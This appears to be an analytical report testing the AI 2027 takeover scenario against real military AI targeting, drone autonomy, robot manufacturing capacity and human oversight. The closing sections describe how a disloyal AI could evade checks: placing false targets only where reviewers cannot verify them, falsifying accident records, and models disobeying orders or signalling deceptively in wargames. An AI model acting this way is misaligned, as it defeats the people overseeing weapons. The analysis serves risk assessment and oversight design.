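Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The officers are anonymous, but their accounts are specific and largely consistent. The army's statement is on the record but general, and the army has an obvious interest in denying the story. Both versions could be partly true. A database can produce a ranked list of suspects without anyone calling it AI, and tired officers may not have followed an order to check each name carefully.

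The army is more open about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. It has said that the Gospel helps produce targets quickly and that a human analyst also makes an identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 in a day.

Lavender and the Gospel are formally on the same rung as Agent Network because a person approves each target, but an officer with 20 seconds can't learn much about a target beyond what the system supplies. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. If the Israeli officers are right, an army can end up approving targets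 with this little knowledge using a fairly simple scoring system, long before it has anything like Agent-5.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching through the drone's camera. Jammers can drown out the signal, and hills or trees can block it as the drone descends, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres. With self-guidance software, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows the target's image and steers itself into it, even if the radio link fails.

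In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That gives armies a strong reason to adopt it, but Bondar counted only about 10,000 drones with AI among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or around 0.5%. The share has probably grown since. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

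Armed forces can also get around jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable, through which a pilot can steer all the way to the target without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a human in control.

Once a self-guiding drone has lost its link, nobody can call it off, as with an AMRAAM missile after launch. But a person has still picked the target, so this is a much smaller step than letting a drone look for targets itself.

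The software is much better at the first job than the second. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told reporters that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The companies interviewed for Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* said they always leave the final decision to strike to a person. They seem to do this at least partly because of the software's limits, and might do it less as the software improves.

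Some exceptions have already been reported. In 2023 the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had attacked targets without human oversight on a small scale. Russia's V2U may do the same. The first claim comes from a manufacturer and the second from an enemy's intelligence service. Investigators can identify a wrecked drone's hardware more easily than they can determine whether a person or the software chose its last target.

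Even a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own runs a small program that recognises vehicles or people and doesn't plan beyond the next attack. Because such drones operate without a radio link, an AI commander trying to turn thousands of them against their owners couldn't redirect them in flight. It would have to change their software or their orders before launch.

### A human-led command for drones

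A four-star officer, rather than an AI, would lead the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy and deploy unmanned weapons. Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to equip its forces. The services would create new career paths for people who work with drones and robots, and each would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

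A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. In a memo on 30 November, they set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its first working capability.

The new command needs legislation, and under the memo officials must confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. Vincent reports that, under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. He could therefore start part of the work without a new law, but probably couldn't create the full command. The memo and Hegseth's speech are good evidence of what the Pentagon intends, but large reorganisations often miss their deadlines.

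None of this by itself makes a weapon more autonomous, because the command could buy drones that people steer as easily as drones that choose their own targets. A single headquarters might still make a later handover to AI simpler, because it could impose common software and orders on much of the force. The American military's drones are now spread across many programs, and a government that wanted one AI to run them would have to connect them piece by piece. The new careers could make a handover harder, because they would produce officers who know how to fight with drones and have a professional interest in staying in charge of them.

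### From many tools to one AI

In AI 2027, Agent-5 interprets the intelligence, plans the war, commands the weapons and directs the factories that make them. The armed forces of 2026 use many separate tools from several companies, and human staffs move the work between them. An American officer might take a target from Maven, a plan from Thunderforge and a supply schedule from an app at Transportation Command. If one tool produced something strange, the officer could compare it with other sources.

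The number of tools overstates this variety, however, because many can run on the same underlying model. Claude powered all of Maven's language features for a long time because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. CBS News reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at other uses of Anthropic's technology in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. A misaligned model used in all these places might mislead each staff in the same way, so officers comparing its answers would find them consistent.

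Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the Pentagon will never again depend on a single AI supplier. Since its dispute with Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks. Michael's promise would be hard to keep if one company's model got as far ahead of its rivals as Agent-5 does in the AI 2027 scenario.

A shared platform could connect the tools even if they run on different models. Feinberg's memo makes AI central to the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could, in theory, go from giving officers information to running operations. Palantir would then be very hard to replace for perhaps a decade. But progress has been slow. Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan and wasn't tracking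 progress towards concrete goals.

AI would also have to do more of the planning that large staffs do now. American air forces usually take 72 hours to plan a day's flights, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests AI could let them reconsider that timetable. CSET makes a similar case for supplying ammunition to artillery. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a planning assistant that Army researchers are testing and that soldiers can direct by drawing on a shared map. Each of these would be another narrow tool until someone let them pass work to one another without an officer in between.

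The last step would be to connect the AI that plans attacks to the weapons. Today an officer who accepts a recommendation from Maven still orders the strike. The new American targeting doctrine anticipates AI starting some steps while a person watches, and such an AI could direct a fleet of drones under one command. If officers began approving a day's plan instead of each attack in it, the AI would have moved from planning to command without anyone announcing a change.

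Armies could reverse most of these changes as long as they kept enough people who could do the work themselves. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that today's large staffs are too slow and make easy targets for Chinese attacks, and that smaller ones built around AI should replace them. That may be true, but the 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people for a job that had once taken 2,000, and an army that made such a cut permanent would have to find and train another 1,980 people before it could switch the AI off.

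## Could AI be put in charge of building the weapons?

AI has a smaller part in making weapons than in choosing targets. Officials, legislators and company managers still decide which weapons to build, and people working with fairly simple machines build them. In AI 2027, that changes within about six months in 2028. Agent-5 plans whole industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by December.

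A government could put AI in charge of its arms industry without ever reaching that figure. But the figure matters to how the scenario ends, because the AI kills people only once it no longer needs them as workers. The best recent estimates suggest that output on this scale is possible within several years of the arrival of AI that can do most human work, but unlikely within one year.

### A million robots a month

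Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now have about 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). A million robots a month would be 12 million a year, about 20 times the 2025 figure, or about 4.3 doublings.

Installations grew by 11% in 2025, and at that rate a 20-fold increase would take about 29 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect much faster growth, with a fully independent robot economy doubling in about a year and one that trades with the human economy doubling sooner. Even at one doubling a year, getting from the 2025 level to 12 million takes 4.3 years, so robots building more robots can't explain the output at the end of 2028. The zones have to take over existing factories and convert them within months.

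How hard this is depends on what counts as a robot. In the slowdown ending, the million robots a month include autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in 2025 the world made 16 million drones, 33 million wheeled robots (most of them vacuum cleaners), about 570,000 robotic arms and only 16,000 humanoids. The world therefore already makes more than a million drones a month, but making a million humanoids a month would take 750 times the 2025 output. To replace human workers, an AI would need machines more like the arms and humanoids than the vacuum cleaners.

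The two countries in the story would also start from very different positions. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. The United States installed 38,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many that year.

### Turning car plants into robot plants

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028, so it can buy the car factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. American plants make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The zones are on course to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year. That would require nearly every car plant in the country, or many new factories, unless a plant could make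 several robots in place of each car.

AI 2027 compares the conversion of factories under AI direction to the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. In its scenario, the conversion goes about five times faster than it did in the war because around a million superintelligent AIs are directing it. AI 2027 describes this as a reasonable guess, but a very uncertain one. Kokotajlo made the same comparison in an interview with Rodriguez, in which he expected superintelligent AI to create a robot economy in months.

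Wartime aircraft production is a good test of the comparison. *Aircraft and Equipment*, an American military statistical record, gives the number of military aircraft that factories delivered each year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 |

Output rose almost 16-fold, or four doublings in four years. The aircraft were also getting bigger, and *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official air force history, puts the increase by weight at 45-fold. At five times the wartime speed, 4.3 doublings would take about ten months measured by number, or a little under eight by weight. The zones in the race ending have about six months. The scenario's figures are therefore roughly consistent with one another, and most of the doubt is about the fivefold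 speed-up.

The Second World War gives one good reason to think AI would speed up weapons production. In 1938 the five leading airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each, and by the end of 1943 they had over 100,000. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on this expansion. A company that could run as many AI managers as it liked would escape that limit. Assembly lines also let manufacturers use workers with little training, and Agent-5 would take this further by giving workers step-by-step instructions through smart glasses.

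However, car plants played a smaller part in the aircraft boom than the comparison implies. Carmakers made 75% of aircraft engines but only 10% of warplanes, according to San Jose State University. Some of their executives also resisted. According to EBSCO, Henry Ford refused a contract in 1940 to make engines for the Royal Air Force, and Alfred Sloan of General Motors worried about the cost of converting his plants and then converting them back. The factory owners in AI 2027 expect huge profits and are eager to take part, so such resistance may not recur.

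Ford agreed to build B-24 bombers, but in a new plant. The company won the contract and broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in February 1941, according to Jalopnik's *Ford Once Made A Mile-Long Factory To Build Bombers*. It was slower to start production than most aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected, because car-making methods were hard to adapt to airframes. Willow Run eventually made a bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* records that the plant finished its 6,000th bomber in September 1944, three and a half years after the contract.

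The expansion also had a head start, because British and French orders in 1939 and 1940 brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. And it took many more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) records that aircraft industry employment grew from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943.

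Changing designs were a constant problem. Combat units kept asking for more armour, guns or fuel, and factories couldn't make the changes without losing output. The air force set up 28 centres to modify finished aircraft, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of existing ones and presumably keep improving, so it would often have to choose between building a better robot and keeping production steady.

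The paper's modern example is the AI data centre that Elon Musk built in about a tenth of the usual time, according to the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips. The paper takes that claim with "a massive grain of salt". A data centre is also an easier case than weapons production, because it is mostly assembled from finished products, and Musk could buy chips that another company already knew how to make.

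### The industrial explosion

A different argument, which Forethought calls the industrial explosion, covers the zones' growth once they are running. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories reproduce themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. All this assumes that AI can already do the economy's mental work and control robots well enough to do the manual work, and that the owners put most of the output into further growth.

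AI 2027 supports a doubling time of about a year with a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes around 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tons, and the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. So a factory can make its own weight in complex machinery in less than a year. But weight is a poor measure of difficulty, because a car plant buys its steel, chips and machine tools from elsewhere and couldn't build another plant from the cars it makes.

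*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by counting what every industry needs from every other. The US government publishes tables showing, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and asked how fast the whole system could grow if it could make its own workers as well as machines.

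Binder estimates that such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because new factories are of little use without workers to staff them. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. The estimate assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so growth could be faster if AI improved production methods.

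But that result describes an economy that is already automated. Binder estimates slower growth during the transition, with total output taking several years to double because the country would begin with few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. AI 2027's annual doubling is therefore easier to believe than its starting point.

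Some people expect even the early growth to be much slower. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to at least 100 million affordable ones. The speaker points to Waymo, whose self-driving technology basically works but whose fleet will still take years to build up.

Binder also describes a reason for governments to allow the zones. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. If one country or American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another that allowed them.

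### Gears, magnets and electricity

Denain and Rivière concluded that the first parts to run out would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The table compares 12 million humanoids a year with the number that today's world supply of each part could equip if no other industry used any.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed for 12 million |
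|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors and precise encoders | 1,250,000 | about 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | about 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | under 3-fold |

None of these is as hard to make as an advanced chip. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Cameras, bearings and batteries are already plentiful.

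Factory space is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. At the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière estimate, making 12 million humanoids a year would require about 133 million square feet. The American aircraft industry had about 175 million at its wartime peak, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. But even with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to set up in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Much of that time is spent installing precision equipment and getting it to work.

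Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots soars at the end of 2027, about when it does in AI 2027. They conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million a year, since small workshops can make them. These estimates assume human managers and mostly exclude robots that build robots, so Agent-5 might do considerably better. Even so, production would reach 12 million humanoids a year at least two years later than in AI 2027 unless the AI made a very large difference.

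A delay would keep the AI dependent on people for longer. If the zones made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled their output each year, they would have built about 32 million more by mid-2030, when Consensus-1 attacks. At the rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible, the AI would have far fewer by then. It could wait, as AI 2027 says it is willing to do, but that would give people more time to find out what it was.

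A shortage of magnets could delay American production sooner than a shortage of gears. Most efficient electric motors use rare-earth magnets, and the International Energy Agency estimates that China makes over 90% of the strongest kind. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The following month Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. China had already imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, in October 2024 and cut off its supply of batteries, which Skydio then had to ration to one per drone.

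An arms race with China would make such cut-offs very likely. But in AI 2027, the two countries' AIs are secretly cooperating, so DeepCent-2 might have reasons to keep magnet exports going, and might be able to if it had enough influence over Chinese officials.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly, because power stations and transmission lines need a lot of equipment and land, and AI data centres would need the same power. Chips are less of a constraint for the robots themselves. In AI 2027, large AIs in data centres do most of the robots' thinking over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI that can handle only simple jobs. This saves chips, but it would also let people weaken a robot army by cutting its links to the data centres.

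### What countries are building now

The Pentagon's recent purchases are tiny by comparison. Its best-known attempt to speed up, Replicator, began in August 2023 and aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025), though MeriTalk reported that it had put thousands more on contract. The exact number is secret. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such weapons.

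The next attempt was Drone Dominance, which grew out of an order from Hegseth in July 2025. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones in the first round at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 in the last at less than half that price. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets. Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* that the Pentagon had accepted the first batch of drones by June 2026 and shipped nearly 2,000 more. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that by August, parts shortages were delaying deliveries from the first round's eleven winners.

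After the second round of its Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Agent-5's zones would make that many robots in two days.

The largest recent delivery was mostly defensive. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports the Pentagon's announcement that Central Command had received more than 25,000 systems that year for about $782 million. Over 24,000 were for stopping enemy drones, and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

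Ukraine shows how much faster a country at war can expand production. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Production began in what Denain and Rivière call artisan workshops, with no large factories. But these drones are cheap and single-use, many use Chinese parts, and making them in such numbers has not given Ukraine an industry that could reproduce itself.

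American companies are now building large plants for more complicated weapons. In January 2025 Anduril announced Arsenal-1, a five-million-square-foot factory near Columbus, Ohio, which it expected to cost about $1 billion. It planned to start production in July 2026 and eventually to make tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year with about 4,000 workers. At 50,000 systems a year per plant, it would take 240 plants to match the zones' output. But Arsenal-1's products include jet-powered combat drones, which are much harder to make than most robots.

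### What AI does in the factory

AI's main use in arms production so far is planning. In December 2025 the US Navy announced that it would spend $448 million to put Palantir's software into shipyards and their suppliers. The Navy reported that in a trial at the submarine builder Electric Boat, the software cut a scheduling task from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes. The yard still has to find welders and wait for steel. Most industrial robots repeat motions that engineers have programmed, but Binder expects this to change as AI learns to see and handle objects.

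People decide what to build, though fewer of them than before. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth put one manager in charge of buying unmanned weapons and defences against them. That manager, Owen West, also leads Project Agincourt. Concentrating these decisions should make buying faster, but an AI adviser would then need to win the trust of only one office instead of dozens.

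Ukraine has gone further in basing its purchases on data. Drone units upload videos of their attacks and earn points for confirmed hits, up to 40 for a destroyed tank. They spend the points on new drones in an online market. Soldiers choose what they buy, but the points influence which targets they attack and which factories get orders. An AI that judged the videos or set the point values could shift a country's weapons production without giving anyone instructions.

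In AI 2027, Agent-5 puts most of the zones' output into new factories, which probably helps hide the danger. An official checking for a secret weapons programme would find plants making mining equipment and assembly robots, which an AI would need if it meant to do without people.

### The steps a zone would skip

A new American weapon normally has to pass through several separate decisions, and emergency powers reach some of them more easily than others.

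| Step | Normal practice | In an emergency | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The armed services justify the need for a weapon | The defence secretary can set aside many of the rules | The Pentagon ended its main joint review in August 2025 |
| Appropriations | Congress votes the money, often two years after planning starts | The president can redirect only limited sums | Little change |
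| Contracts | Companies compete | Officials can skip competition and put defence orders first | Wider use of agreements exempt from most procurement rules |
| Testing | Major weapons face independent trials before full production | The defence secretary can shorten or postpone some trials | The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office in 2025 |
| Permits | Factories must meet environmental, safety and local rules | Exemptions are narrow | Agencies shortened environmental reviews in 2025 |

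Money is the hardest of these to get around, because the Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Presidents have sometimes redirected money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency and moved $3.6 billion from military construction projects to a border wall. The special power to buy urgently needed equipment also has spending limits.

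The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies fill military orders before civilian ones. In the slowdown ending, the President uses it to close rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and the companies' leaders cooperate. Using emergency powers against unwilling owners is riskier. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority.

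No American law provides for zones like those in AI 2027. Existing foreign-trade zones mainly reduce or delay customs duties. A president could offer federal land and speed up permits, but waiving environmental, labour and safety laws wholesale would take an act of Congress. Creating such zones would be easier in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and has run special economic zones since 1980.

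Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it passed a law that let the president authorise war contracts without following the usual rules. A convincing warning of a Chinese first strike might have a similar effect, particularly on members already taking advice from Agent-5. Congress could then remove the legal obstacles within weeks, leaving the gears, magnets and power stations as the main causes of delay.

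Much of the buildup might never need this permission, because procurement law covers only what the government buys. A privately funded company, like those in AI 2027, could pay for robot factories without a military requirement, a vote in Congress or a weapons test. It would still need permits, but the Pentagon's rules would apply only when the Pentagon ordered something, and by then an AI might have been running the factories for years.

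## Would human approval and testing catch an unreliable or disloyal AI?

In AI 2027, Agent-5 passes every check that people make. Real armed forces rely on similar checks, which they designed mostly to catch machines that make mistakes. An unreliable AI fails whether or not anyone is looking, so these checks can catch it. They may do almost nothing against a disloyal AI, meaning a misaligned one that hides its goals, because it could choose when to fail.

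### How people respond to a machine's advice

The usual worry about human approval is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. To measure this, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

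Participants practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

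People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched in 20% of cases, people with a moderate amount in 25%, and people with the most in 16%. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people who know more have learned when to doubt it. People also switched more often when the task was harder.

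But changing an answer can be reasonable. On average, participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how often a trained operator would accept a machine's mistake.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first study. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was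 wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

The researchers, one of whom works at West Point, suspect that its training explains the gap, but they can't prove it. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys of American cadets and military personnel by Paul Lushenko and others, which found that respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These surveys record opinions, which may not predict what officers do during a war.

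The West Point result is reassuring about unreliable AI but less so about disloyal AI, because the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested. That is sensible, but it would make it easier for an AI with a good test record to mislead well-trained officers.

An officer could defer to a disloyal AI without being biased. Suppose an AI identifies 95% of aircraft correctly, an officer identifies 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time, so the officer should usually defer to it. Agent-5 would have earned such deference long before abusing it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with machines that are consistently accurate than with those whose accuracy varies.

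Neither experiment could measure what happens when a system leaves out information. If a planning AI hid an enemy unit or left a good option off its list, the approving officer would have nothing to reject.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

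The Patriot's crew had a chance to prevent the first accident. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as cascades of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued partly because of an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

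Telling crews to trust the machine less would not have fully solved the problem. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

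The aircraft experiments can't show which of these errors is more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But their trial count is about what one would expect if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

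Investigators could find the Patriot's faults because they had radar data, witnesses and a second accident for comparison, and because the system was not trying to mislead them. An AI that deliberately arranged a friendly-fire accident might also keep the records that investigators would rely on, which could allow it to falsify them.

### A veto lasting seconds

An officer with a few seconds to stop a strike has to notice a problem, understand it and act, usually while relying on a display filled in by the AI being supervised. If the officer does nothing, the strike goes ahead.

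Armies could often give officers more than 20 seconds to review each target. At that pace, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same review would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A large army can easily find 21 people, so outside emergencies such as missile defence, a very short review is often a staffing choice. But an army that bought AI partly to shrink its targeting staff may be reluctant to hire them back as reviewers.

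More time to review targets wouldn't help if commanders had already decided to accept the errors. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, which commanders made before any officer looked at a name.

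An officer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. An officer who has it for a fifth of the targets, and catches half of the errors among those, would stop only a tenth of an unreliable AI's mistakes. Even so, if 100 of the day's 1,000 targets were wrong, the officer would find about ten, enough to show that the system has a serious problem.

A disloyal AI that knew which targets the officer could check would put false targets only among those the officer couldn't. The officer would then find no false targets and might conclude that the system was unusually accurate. Giving the officer an hour per target wouldn't change this. Having a separate team investigate randomly chosen targets would help more, provided that the AI couldn't predict the selection or influence the team's sources.

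### Language models in simulated crises

If officers tend to follow an AI's advice, what it advises matters. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis.

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally resorted to extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour.

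Those models are now several generations old. In 2025 Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1, and found that better reasoning didn't solve the problem. Some of the models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, which is closer to what happens in takeover accounts than just giving bad advice.

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

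At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
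| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the conflict had escalated, it usually went further than it had signalled. An army that had tested either model only in calm exercises would have misjudged how it would act in a crisis. Payne concludes that safety evaluators need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

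These results are weak evidence of how AI would behave in real command. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with invented countries and set conditions for victory. Some of the instructions encouraged risk-taking, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model might have been playing the sort of leader the story seemed to call for, and giving up territory to end a crisis made losing more likely. No people played in the tournament, so there is no way to tell how officers would have done under the same rules. Since the game allowed bluffing, Claude's misleading signals aren't evidence that it would deceive its own side.

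AI Frontiers argues that no government would delegate a nuclear launch to AI and that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice on one. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is a good answer to headlines about AI starting a nuclear war, but a weaker one to concerns about AI advisers in a conventional war. If a planning system had the same tendency to avoid concessions as Payne's models, every option the commander saw might be some form of attack.

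There is little sign that these studies have made armed forces more cautious. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions came before Payne's study, and the launch ban in the Senate's draft revives a proposal that predates all of these studies. Four months after Payne's study, the Pentagon started Agent Network to draft options for commanders.

### What acceptance tests measure

Officers trust a weapon mainly because it has passed acceptance testing, the trials a military requires before fielding a system. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees major weapons trials. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of scandals, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recalls in a letter to Hegseth. The scandals included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests. The testing office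 assesses whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, whether troops can keep it working, whether it can survive an attack, and whether it does enough damage.

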